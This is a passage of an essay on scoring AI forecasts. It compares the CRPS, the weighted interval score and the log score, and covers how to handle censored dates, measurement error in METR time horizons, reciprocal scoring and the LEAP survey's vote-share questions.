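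For a flat forecast between *a* and *b* and an outcome *y*, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) gives the CRPS as ((*y* − *a*)² + (*b* − *y*)²) / 2(*b* − *a*) − (*b* − *a*)/6. With a range from 0 to 100, the CRPS is 8.3 if the outcome is 50, 17.3 if it is 80 and 33.3 if it is 100.

Weather forecasters like the distance formula because they often run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, and they can put the results into the formula without fitting a curve to them. If a forecaster gives only a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome. An organiser can therefore compare people who state their uncertainty with people who don't.

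### The weighted interval score

Few people will draw a complete curve under time pressure, and a small set of quantiles is nearly as good. Suppose a forecaster gives a median *m* and *K* central intervals, and let α be the probability that each interval leaves outside. The weighted interval score that Bracher and colleagues recommend is

(½ |*y* − *m*| + the sum over the intervals of (α/2) × interval score) / (*K* + ½).

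This is twice the average pinball loss of the forecaster's stated quantiles, so it approaches the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows. Cotra stated a median and one 60 per cent interval, so *K* is 1 and α is 0.4. The table gives the scores in hours, where lower is better. It includes the hypothetical rival whose 60 per cent interval was 20 to 30 hours, here with the same median of 24, and a forecaster who said only "24 hours".

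| Final figure | Cotra (15, 24, 40) | Rival (20, 24, 30) | "24 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 40 hours | 8.7 | 13.3 | 16 |
| 100 hours | 68.7 | 73.3 | 76 |

At 100 hours, the distance from the outcome affects the score far more than anything else. Cotra's wider range scores better than the single number, but only by about a tenth.

The weighted interval score became popular during the Covid-19 pandemic. In earlier influenza contests run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams assigned probabilities to a fixed set of bins. Bracher and colleagues point out that no sensible set of bins existed for Covid deaths, which varied enormously between places and from month to month. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research groups, instead asked each team for a median and eleven central intervals, with coverage from 10 to 98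 per cent. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, still calls the score the "de facto standard" in epidemiology.

An organiser can split the score into penalties for width, for forecasting too high and for forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues do this for two influenza models from the 2016/17 season. The models' ranges were about equally wide, but one model was penalised more for outcomes outside them, and its average score was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for the other. The separate penalties show a forecaster what went wrong, which the total alone can't do.

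The approximation works well with 23 quantiles. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza models with both the weighted interval score and the CRPS, the two scores agreed almost perfectly.

### The log score for a quantity

For a continuous quantity, every exact value has probability zero, so the log score uses the forecast's probability density (probability per unit) at the outcome. The score is ln *f*(*y*), where *f* is the density and *y* the outcome, and higher is better. A forecaster who thinks every value from 0 to 100 hours is equally likely has a density of 0.01 per hour and scores −4.6 if the outcome is anywhere in that range. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly from 10 to 90 hours scores −4.4 if the outcome is in that range and minus infinity if it is not.

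Honest reporting maximises a forecaster's expected logarithmic score. If *g* is the density that the forecaster believes in, the expected gain from reporting *f* instead is the average of ln(*f*/*g*) under *g*. The logarithm of a positive number is never more than the number minus one, so this gain is at most the average of *f*/*g* under *g*, minus one. That is at most zero, because the probabilities in *f* add up to no more than 100 per cent.

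Density depends on the units, so a forecast in minutes gets a log score 4.1 points lower than the same forecast in hours. The difference is the same for every forecaster, so comparisons between them don't change. Density can also exceed 1, so log scores for quantities can be positive.

Organisers have to decide how to handle infinite penalties, and in the influenza contests they cut off the log score at −10. Bracher and colleagues note that the score was then no longer proper, since a forecaster incurs no extra penalty for changing a very small probability to zero. The incentive to do this is slight, because a forecaster gains by rounding a probability down to zero only if it is below about one in 8,000.

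Metaculus restricts the forecast instead of changing the scoring rule. It rescales each question's range to a length of 1 and adds a flat density of 0.01 to every forecast. According to documentation for Metaculus' forecasting interface, a submitted cumulative curve must already rise by at least this much at every step, so forecasters know what the platform will score. Forecasters can't assign zero probability to a part of the range they think impossible, but mixing 1 per cent of a flat forecast into an honest one lowers the expected log score by at most about 0.01.

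Metaculus also caps the density at about 35, so the sharpest possible forecast puts nearly all its probability into about a thirty-fifth of the range, or some 14 hours on a question running from 0 to 500 hours. If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes/no question, using the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome beyond that end. On the same question, outcomes of 510 and 5,000 hours would therefore earn the same score.

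The floor makes a large difference to overconfident forecasters' scores. Suppose Cotra and the rival had each fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to their ranges, on a question running from 0 to 200 hours. If the final figure were 24 hours, the rival's log score would be better than Cotra's by 0.9. If it were 100 hours, the rival's would be worse by about 14 without the floor, but by only 2 with it. The floor keeps one very bad score from deciding a tournament, but it also removes most of the penalty for a range that was far too narrow.

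Metaculus' baseline score rescales the log score so that a flat forecast gets 0. Its minimum is −230 for questions about quantities and −897 for yes/no questions. A forecaster therefore loses about a quarter as many points for an extreme mistake about a number of hours as for one on a yes/no question.

### What each score charges for the wrong width

Suppose a forecaster's belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but they report one with the same centre and a different width. The honest report has an expected CRPS of 0.564. The table shows how much worse each of the other reports scores on average, and how often its "80 per cent" interval would contain the outcome.

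| Reported standard deviation | Actual coverage of the 80% interval | Added to the CRPS | Lost from the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 0% | 0.234 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 1 (honest) | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.092 | 0.32 |

The CRPS penalizes doubling the width twice as much as halving it, while the log score penalizes halving it two and a half times as much as doubling it. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) gives the general theory behind these asymmetries.

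Under the CRPS, the expected penalty for reporting twice the width you believe is exactly double the penalty for reporting half of it. The expected penalty for misreporting is the squared gap between the reported and believed curves, added up over all thresholds, so it stays the same if the two curves swap places. Reporting a width of 2 when you believe 1 therefore has the same penalty as reporting 1 when you believe 2. In units twice as large, the second case becomes a report of 0.5 and a belief of 1, and its penalty halves because the CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, for a distribution of any shape, the CRPS penalizes overstating the width by some factor more than understating it by the same factor.

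Under the log score, a forecaster who halves the width of a bell curve gains 0.69 on every outcome, because the curve is twice as tall. The score also subtracts half the squared distance between the outcome and the centre, measured in reported standard deviations. That penalty averages 0.5 for the honest report and 2 when the width is halved, so the net loss is 1.5 − 0.69 = 0.81. Doubling the width loses 0.69 from the flatter curve but reduces the average penalty by 0.375, for a net loss of 0.32. Buchweitz and colleagues find that halving the width loses more than doubling it for bell curves, exponential distributions and bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a common shape for beliefs about AI time horizons. The difference disappears for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and reverses for a few others.

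These comparisons are between equal ratios. Between equal steps, the CRPS also penalizes the narrow report more. The penalty is 0.046 for a curve 0.5 times the correct width and 0.028 for one 1.5 times the correct width. The CRPS therefore penalizes overconfidence, but lightly. A forecaster who gives a single number, with no uncertainty, gets the same average score as one whose curve is 2.83 times as wide as it should be.

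Real forecasts show the same pattern. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading Covid forecasting teams by both scores. The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher by the log score than by the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher by the CRPS. One team was sixth by the log score and second by the CRPS. In Bracher and colleagues' influenza data, two related models did well on the CRPS but exceptionally badly on the log score, because their central guesses were accurate but their distributions were far too narrow.

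A platform worried about false precision has good reason to prefer the log score. The advantage applies only to forecasters who are careless or unsure, because neither score gives a forecaster with a definite belief any incentive to misstate it. Under the log score, a forecaster who can't decide between a narrow curve and one twice as wide risks less by choosing the wide one, whereas under the CRPS the penalty for choosing the wrong curve is the same either way.

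Buchweitz and colleagues also study forecasters who are unsure how wide their forecast should be. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 and has to report a single bell curve. The best standard deviation to report is 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS. Both are larger than 1, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2, so doubt about the width is a reason to widen the forecast, especially under the log score.

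Metaculus' floor reduces the penalty for reporting too narrow a distribution but doesn't remove it. If the forecaster's honest standard deviation is a twentieth of the question's range, the penalty for halving the width is about 0.59 instead of 0.81, and the penalty for doubling it stays at 0.32.

### Two Metaculus forecasts of AI

Metaculus once published two combined forecasts for each question. The Community Prediction was a median of members' forecasts that gave more weight to recent ones. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to members with good track records, then made the result more extreme to correct for crowds' usual underconfidence. In 2023 Peter Mühlbacher and two colleagues at Metaculus scored both on the AI questions that had resolved by then.

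| | 64 yes/no questions, Brier score | 88 questions about quantities, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast of total ignorance | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower is better in both columns. The Metaculus Prediction was more accurate on the yes/no questions and slightly less accurate on the quantities.

The Community Prediction did better than the Metaculus Prediction on AI quantities, both by these CRPS figures and by Metaculus' log scores, which were 0.969 for the Community Prediction and 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction. Higher log scores are better on Metaculus, whereas a lower CRPS is better. One reader assumed that lower was better for both and thought the two scores had ranked the forecasts in opposite orders. The order changed only between quantities and yes/no questions.

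The size of the gap depended on the score. The Metaculus team regarded the two forecasts as roughly level on the CRPS, but the 0.127 difference in log score means that the Community Prediction typically gave about 14 per cent more density to the actual outcome. The team blamed overconfidence. On the AI questions with the worst scores, the community's curves were already too narrow, and making them more extreme narrowed them further. Further narrowing hardly affects a CRPS that is already bad, but it can keep lowering the log score.

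With 88 questions and a CRPS gap of 0.007, the ranking is weak evidence about which method was better. The team's other conclusion, that forecasters did better on quantities than on yes/no questions, also needs care, because the CRPS on a rescaled range averages Brier scores over all thresholds in the range. If the question writer sets a wide range, many of those thresholds are easy.

### Should near misses count?

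A score is local if it depends only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only local score that is also proper. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that scores should be local, and gives examples in which the CRPS gives a better score to a forecaster who had ruled out what happened.

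In a simple example in Du's style, Alice gives equal probability to a time horizon of 40 or 60 hours, and Bob gives equal probability to 50 or 80. The time horizon turns out to be 50 hours. Bob gave that value half of his probability and Alice gave it none, but Alice scores better, with a CRPS of 5 to Bob's 7.5 (lower is better).

Alice's win looks less absurd when we compare the forecasts at each threshold. For thresholds between 40 and 50 hours, Bob better predicted whether the figure would be below the threshold. Between 50 and 60, they did equally well. Between 60 and 80, Alice was certain that the figure would be below the threshold, while Bob gave it only a 50 per cent chance. Alice's forecast was more useful for planning around whether AI agents will pass 70 hours, but Bob's was more useful for judging which theory of AI progress was right, since the outcome refuted Alice's theory.

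Du gives two further arguments for the log score. First, differences in the score are easy to interpret. A forecaster who is ahead by 0.69 on average has typically given twice the density to what happened. Second, the log score gives the same comparison between forecasts whatever scale the organiser uses. Du shows that the CRPS can reverse the ranking of two wind speed forecasts if the organiser cubes the speeds to get wind power. Similarly, the CRPS ranking of forecasts of AI time horizons can depend on whether the organiser counts hours or doublings.

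Bracher and colleagues prefer scores that reward forecasts for being close to the outcome, at least when outcomes are hard to predict. They compare two forecasts of how many hospital beds a place will need, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual number is 190. The log score is slightly better for the first forecast (−9.37 against −9.69) because its tail is a little fatter, but forecasters seldom give much thought to the far tails. The weighted interval score is clearly better for the second (87.8 against 103.9). The second was also more useful, because a hospital that prepared for the 95 per cent quantile would have had 128 beds under it and 118 under the first.

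Changing the log score to give credit for near misses can reward forecasters for hiding their uncertainty. Until the 2018/19 season, organisers of the influenza contests gave credit for all the probability within a set distance of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks three neighbouring bins are equally likely, and the score counts the outcome's bin and the bins on either side. An honest report earns the full score of 0 if the outcome falls in the middle bin and ln(2/3) = −0.41 otherwise. Putting all the probability on the middle bin earns the full score in all three cases. The CRPS also gives credit for near misses, but it stays proper.

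An organiser who cares mostly about very long time horizons can also give those thresholds more weight in the CRPS, and the score remains proper, whereas simply weighting the log score makes it improper.

When Metaculus revised its scoring in 2023, its staff compared local and distance-sensitive scores and surveyed users. Many users found it counterintuitive that a local score gives no credit for being close, and many found distance-sensitive scores confusing for forecasts with two peaks. The votes were fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score. Its staff already preferred the log score to the Brier score because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10 and above 90 per cent, and they wanted good forecasts of rare, consequential events. One member of the team that scored the AI questions thought that local scores were more appealing in theory but probably added noise in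 practice.

I would choose a score for AI forecasts mainly by how readers use them. If the main danger is a confident range that turns out to be far from the outcome, the log score is the better choice, with a floor low enough that a forecaster still notices the loss. If readers mostly use the forecasts to prepare for a rough quantity, the CRPS measures the error that matters to them.

Some proper scores fall between the log score and the CRPS. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes one from 2012, the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which adds up the log penalty over all thresholds, whereas the CRPS adds up the Brier penalty. It accounts for distance but gives a large penalty when the outcome is one the forecaster thought nearly impossible. For the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, halving the width adds about 0.65 to the penalty and doubling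 it adds about 0.51. The score therefore still penalizes false precision more than excess width, but by a much smaller margin than the log score does.

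## Scoring outcomes that grow fast, arrive late or are hard to measure

The pinball loss, the interval score, the CRPS and the log score all compare a forecast with an outcome, but the outcomes of AI questions are often hard to score. A quantity may double several times during a tournament, an event may not happen before the tournament ends, a measurement may be wrong by a factor of two or more, and some questions have no answer for decades. An organiser can adapt a proper score to most of these problems, but the most obvious adaptation is often improper.

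### Quantities that keep doubling

The interval score and the CRPS are in the units of the quantity being forecast, so the same percentage error counts for more when the quantity is larger. Suppose the longest AI time horizon on five successive dates is 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours, and two people forecast each figure with a single number. The first forecasts half the right figure on the first four dates and the exact figure on the last. The second is exactly right on the first four dates and forecasts 40 hours on the last. The first forecaster's errors add up to 37.5 hours and the second's to 40, so the second scores worse despite being wrong only once. In any series that doubles at each step, a given percentage error on the last question adds more to the total than the same percentage error on all the earlier ones together.

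In an epidemic, the CRPS gives most weight to large places and to the peak of a wave, and little to whether a forecaster saw an upswing coming while case numbers were still low. To correct this, *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, by Nikos Bosse and colleagues, proposes scoring the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, or some other strictly increasing function of both. Forecasters in finance, hydrology and meteorology already work with transformed quantities.

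The transformed score is still proper, for the same reason as the pinball loss on a logarithmic scale, but it weights errors differently. On the raw scale, the CRPS adds up Brier penalties with equal weight on every hour, so the thresholds between 100 and 200 hours count a hundred times as much as those between 1 and 2, whereas on a logarithmic scale every doubling has the same weight.

Dividing each raw score by the outcome, to turn it into a percentage error, is improper. Errors on small outcomes then count for more, so a forecaster gains by reporting a number that is too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 10, 24 and 100 hours are equally likely, so their median is 24. If the penalty is the distance between report and outcome divided by the outcome, reporting 24 gives an average penalty of 0.72 and reporting 10 gives 0.49. Taking logarithms before scoring avoids this because it applies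 the same rule to every outcome.

On the logarithmic scale, Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is ln(40/15) = 0.98 wide. If the final figure is 100 hours, it misses the top of the range by ln(100/40) = 0.92. The multiplier for a 60 per cent interval is 5, so the score is 0.98 + 5 × 0.92 = 5.6, compared with 325 on the raw scale. The hypothetical rival's range of 20 to 30 hours scores 6.4. A final figure of 6 hours would also give Cotra's range a score of 5.6, because it misses the bottom by the same factor of 2.5. On the raw scale it would score only 70, because a figure below the range can miss it by at most 15 hours. Averaging the logarithmic scores over many questions gives the mean log interval score.

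Logarithms to base 2 give the score in doublings, which are easier to picture. Cotra's range is 1.4 doublings wide, and 100 hours is 1.3 doublings above it. On the trend Cotra started from, 1.3 doublings take eight or nine months. When a quantity doubles at a steady rate, an error in doublings can therefore be converted into an error in time.

The logarithm makes the lower end of a range matter more. If Cotra had said 1 to 40 hours instead of 15 to 40, the raw width would have been 39 instead of 25, but the logarithmic width would have been 3.7 instead of 0.98. A lower end of zero would make the logarithmic width infinite. For counts that can be zero, such as the number of accidents in a year, organisers usually add one to the forecast and the outcome before taking logarithms.

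Bracher and colleagues argued for keeping the raw scale in epidemics, because hospitals fill up when the numbers are large. Someone who worries mainly about very capable AI could make the same argument for long time horizons. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper objection to any choice of scale, arguing that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Evidence about time horizons supports this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although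 both are tenfold increases.

So equal distances on a logarithmic scale are not equal gains in ability. The scale is still useful because, when a quantity grows by multiplication, forecasters' errors tend to grow with it, and using the scale stops the last and largest outcome from deciding the tournament. The organiser has to announce the scale in advance, because the choice can change who wins under every score discussed here except the log score.

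### Benchmarks with a ceiling

A benchmark score, the percentage of test questions that an AI system answers correctly, cannot keep doubling. As it nears 100, forecast ranges become narrow even if the forecaster knows little. Going from 50 to 55 per cent removes a tenth of the errors, and going from 90 to 95 removes half of them, but both steps count equally in the raw interval score.

The log odds of a benchmark score of *s* per cent, ln(*s*/(100 − *s*)), stretch the top of the scale. A rise from 50 to 55 becomes 0.20, while a rise from 90 to 95 becomes 0.75. The function is strictly increasing, so the scoring rule stays proper. However, the log odds are infinite at 100, and an AI system may well answer every question correctly. Adding half a point to both the correct and the incorrect percentages keeps every value finite and puts a perfect result at 5.3.

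Forecasters also have to assign some probability to the ceiling itself. If someone gives a 30 per cent chance that the best system will reach 100 by December, their 80 and 90 per cent quantiles are both 100. Reporting the same value twice is honest, and the pinball loss adds no penalty for it. The harder problem is that the practical ceiling is often lower than 100, because some test questions have wrong answer keys, and nobody knows exactly how many.

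Transforming a test's results cannot restore information that the test no longer provides. Once every forecaster expects a result between 95 and 100 per cent, they get similar scores, and the remaining differences depend more on faulty test questions than on AI progress. An organiser can instead ask when a system will first pass 90 per cent, so that the uncertainty is about a date, which has no upper limit.

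### Dates, and events that have not happened yet

Suppose a question opens in January 2027 and asks when an AI system will first reach some milestone, with a range that ends in January 2030. If the milestone has not happened by then, the organiser knows only that the date is later. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as they do when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive.

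The log score handles censoring easily. If the event happens inside the question's range, the score is the logarithm of the density the forecaster gave to that date; otherwise, it is the logarithm of the total probability they gave to dates after the range. Metaculus already scores outcomes beyond the end of a question's range this way. For example, one forecaster might spread 30 per cent evenly over the dates before 2030, and another might spread 90 per cent over the same dates. The second would score 1.1 higher if the milestone happened before 2030, and the first would score 1.9 higher if it didn't.

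The rule is proper because it is the ordinary log score for what the organiser will see, either a date or "later". The score does not depend on how a forecaster divides the late probability between 2031 and 2090.

Leaving out questions whose event has not happened distorts forecasts of AI progress. If questions are scored in 2030, a forecaster who gives a milestone a 30 per cent chance of arriving before then is scored only if it does. The report that scores best therefore puts all the probability before 2030, which makes the forecaster look more confident of early dates than they are.

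The other mistake is to treat the cut-off as the outcome. Suppose an event has not happened by the 2030 cut-off, and the organiser records its date as 2030. A forecaster who honestly reports a median of 2034 is then scored as four years off, while a report of 2030 has no error. The organiser can fix this by also counting any forecast quantile later than the cut-off as the cut-off, so that reporting 2034 carries no penalty. For the CRPS, the organiser adds up the Brier penalties only for thresholds up to the cut-off, where the answer to every yes/no question is known.

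All of this assumes the cut-off does not depend on the event. If the organiser stops watching because progress has been unusually fast or slow, the remaining cases are no longer a fair sample. This is a serious risk when a test can stop working as AI systems improve.

### When a question resolves early

A related problem affects yes/no questions with a deadline. A question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. Metaculus scores every forecast for as long as it stands and averages the scores over the life of the question. When a question resolves early, Metaculus uses what it calls score truncation. It gives every forecaster a score of zero for the time between the resolution and the scheduled close, and counts that time in the average.

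This example shows why the zeros are necessary. Suppose a question runs for two years and can resolve only at the end of each year. A forecaster gives the event a 30 per cent chance in the first year and, if it has not happened, a 30 per cent chance in the second. The honest forecast in the first year, that the event will happen within the two years, is therefore 51 per cent. The table shows how much of the final score depends on that forecast, with and without the zeros.

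| What happens | Chance | Weight if only open time counts | Weight with truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes after one year | 30% | 1 | ½ |
| Yes after two years | 21% | ½ | ½ |
| No | 49% | ½ | ½ |

If the score is averaged only over the time the question is open, an early "yes" gives the first year's forecast double weight. The weighted chance of "yes" is 0.30 + 0.105 = 0.405 and that of "no" is 0.245, so the best report is 0.405/0.65, or 62 per cent. With truncation all the weights are equal, and the best report is the forecaster's actual probability, 51 per cent. The distortion grows when a question has more possible resolution dates. If the same 51 per cent were spread over 24 months with an equal risk in each, and the question could resolve at the end of any month, the best report in the first month would be about 82 per cent.

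Metaculus describes the principle as scoring each day as if it were a separate question, with weights decided in advance. Forecasters often dislike the result. If someone gives 90 per cent on a two-year question and it resolves "yes" after three months, their baseline score is 85 for those three months and zero for the other 21, which averages about 11.

Fast AI progress makes early resolutions common, which biases any ranking of forecasters made before the deadlines pass. Suppose there are a hundred questions about whether something will happen by 2030, each with a 30 per cent chance of resolving "yes". Halfway through, perhaps 15 have resolved, all of them "yes". A forecaster who answered 95 per cent to every question would appear far ahead of one who correctly answered 30 per cent, until the 70 or so "no" resolutions arrived after the deadline.

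### Outcomes with large measurement errors

A forecast of the time horizon is scored against METR's estimate, which can be far from the truth. METR measures how long skilled people take to do each of its tasks, has the AI agent attempt every task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50 per cent.

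The method needs tasks on both sides of the crossing point, and long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) increased its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This reduced the upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR then estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the tasks were nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in the collection that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

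METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 also changed. In February it was 14 and a half hours. On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours. A question about what METR reports needs to specify the day the organiser will read the chart.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that need judgement (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Progress is still exponential on some of the work, but models are weaker at tasks that depend on judgement than at coding. One open-ended task required models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. METR can therefore still measure long tasks that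 a computer can check, though with large errors, and it can measure judgement only by relying on the opinions of human graders.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined another source of error, the times people take to complete the tasks. METR's analysis treats these times as exact, though some come from only a few attempts and others are guesses for tasks that nobody finished. Allowing for this widens the intervals around the time horizons by 14 per cent. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate.

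### What to predict when the measurement is noisy

A forecaster's score depends on the published figure, so the forecaster should predict that figure, including its measurement error. Suppose Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours had described the true time horizon, and METR's estimate at the end of the year were as uncertain as its estimate for Opus 4.6. On a natural logarithmic scale, Cotra's range corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.58, and METR's interval to a measurement error of about 0.64. If the two are independent, the published figure has a standard deviation of 0.87, the square root of the sum of their squares. Its 60 per cent range is then about 12 to 50 hours, and the chance that it exceeds 40 hours rises from about 20 per cent to about 28.

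When a question asks about the longest time horizon, measurement error adds an upward bias as well as noise. Suppose three models each had a true time horizon of 24 hours, and METR measured each with an independent error of that size. The highest of the three estimates would typically be about 40 hours. METR uses the same tasks and human times for every model, so the errors are partly shared and the actual bias is smaller, but it is still upward.

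Noise can also make a good forecaster look bad. A forecaster might know the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale and report exactly that. Scored against the noisy figure, this forecaster's expected log score is 1.4 worse than that of someone who has the same central guess but reports a standard deviation of 0.7. The narrower forecast scores worse because it accurately describes the true value but doesn't allow for the error in measuring it.

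A platform can do the conversion itself. It publishes a description of the measurement error in advance, asks forecasters for their beliefs about the true value, blurs each forecast by the stated error, and scores the blurred forecast against the published figure. An honest report then becomes the forecast that the person would make for the published figure, so the score remains proper. If the platform understates the error, forecasters will want to widen their reports to compensate, so the method depends on an accurate error estimate.

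Scoring a forecast against METR's central figure is better than averaging the score over all the values in its published interval, although averaging sounds fairer. The central figure already contains the measurement error, so averaging over the interval counts that error twice. The table gives the 60 per cent range that a forecaster with Cotra's belief should report in each case.

| How the organiser scores the forecast | Best 60 per cent range |
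|---|---|
| Against the true time horizon, if anybody knew it | 15 to 40 hours |
| Against METR's central estimate | 12 to 50 hours |
| Averaged over METR's interval | 10 to 60 hours |

Measurement error reduces the scoring advantage of knowing more, even when everybody forecasts the published figure correctly. Without measurement error, a forecaster who cuts the standard deviation of their belief from 0.58 to 0.3 improves their expected log score by 0.66. With METR's error, the gain is 0.20, so an organiser would need many more questions to tell the two levels of knowledge apart.

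The greatest danger is that the organiser cancels a question because the measurement failed. In March, Cotra thought METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure the best agents through the end of the year, and made the guess of more than 100 hours conditional on somebody being able to measure it. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the time horizon will pass 50 hours. If it does, METR has only a one in four chance of publishing a figure, and if it doesn't, METR will certainly publish one. The organiser cancels the question when there is no figure. There is then a 15 per cent chance that the horizon passes 50 hours and the question is scored, and a 40 per cent chance that it doesn't and the question is scored, so the best report is 15/55, or 27 per cent. The forecaster expects rapid progress but gains by forecasting slow progress, because the question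 is usually cancelled if progress is rapid.

The question writer can prevent this by making "too high to measure" one of the possible outcomes. If METR says only that the figure is above 16 hours, the organiser scores the total probability the forecaster gave to figures above 16, as with a date forecast for an event that has not happened yet. Forecasters then get some credit for expecting rapid progress, though a forecast of 20 hours scores the same as a forecast of 200.

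Question writers can also choose quantities that are less noisy. The doubling time over several years is a safer subject than the level in December, judging by ErnestScribbler's results. Question writers can also ask how many of a fixed set of long tasks a model solves, which requires no curve and no assumption about how difficulty rises with human time. To choose between methods of estimating the horizon, they can use Fithian's approach. He used proper scoring rules to test how well each method predicted results it had not been fitted to, and his own more flexible estimates did better.

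Even a careful question about time horizons two years ahead depends partly on what METR chooses to measure and publish. METR says it may skip some releases or take a long time to publish, and in the summer its list of models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The definition of a time horizon could also change. Cotra doubts that the concept works for tasks lasting several weeks, because people can split most such projects into pieces and work on them in parallel. A colleague at METR suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

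### Questions with no answer for decades

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. In 2021, Karger and colleagues described one way around this, which they called reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and asks each member to predict the other group's median answer. The score is the distance between the prediction and that median, so it is available as soon as both groups finish.

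The argument for the method is that a forecaster who thinks the other group is careful and well informed can best predict its answer from the evidence about the question itself. If everyone reasons this way, both groups report what they believe.

However, honest reporting is only one of the stable outcomes. If everyone expects everyone else to say 50 per cent, each person's best report is also 50 per cent. Keeping the groups apart prevents an explicit agreement, but they could still converge through a shared habit or a well-known number.

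The method also discourages forecasters from using private evidence. Suppose a forecaster has evidence that raises their probability of some AI disaster from 10 to 40 per cent, and expects the other group, which lacks it, to settle on 12. If the penalty is the squared gap between the two forecasts, reporting 40 brings a penalty of about 0.08 and reporting 12 brings almost none. If forecasts were scored against the actual outcome, reporting 40 would earn the better score on average.

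Reciprocal scoring can also reward groups for agreeing on an answer that depends on how the question is worded. In a survey published in 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when respondents were asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Two groups that saw the same wording could agree closely and be rewarded, whichever wording it was, even though the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000.

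Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster's range reflects uncertainty about the other group's median rather than about the event. A forecaster may think the chance of a catastrophe could reasonably be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent but be sure that the other group's median will lie between 2 and 4 per cent, so the honest range to report is 2 to 4 per cent. To find out how uncertain people are about the event, the organiser also has to ask them to predict the other group's typical lower and upper quantiles.

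### Vote shares and probabilities in the LEAP survey

A panel can also settle a question after the event. Forecasters still have an incentive to use private evidence, since the panel will have seen what happened. A panel can also settle questions that no single measurement could answer. The best-known example in AI forecasting comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It includes more than 300 experts, 60 forecasters with excellent track records, and 1,400 members of the public.

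LEAP gave its members descriptions of AI in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked them what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28 per cent for slow and 23 per cent for rapid. When the institute announced the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

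Critics objected that the scenarios did not cover every outcome. Even the slow scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and there was no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that the phrase "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and agreed to add it to the results.

The more serious objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expected 30 per cent of panellists to choose the slow scenario would answer "30" whether they were 51 per cent or 99 per cent sure of that figure. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote is different from giving them a 55 per cent chance of winning.

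In each row of the table, the forecaster expects, on average, about 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid", so readers can learn little from the number.

| Belief about the vote in 2030 | Best report, squared error | Best report, distance | Honest 80 per cent range | Chance that "rapid" gets most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
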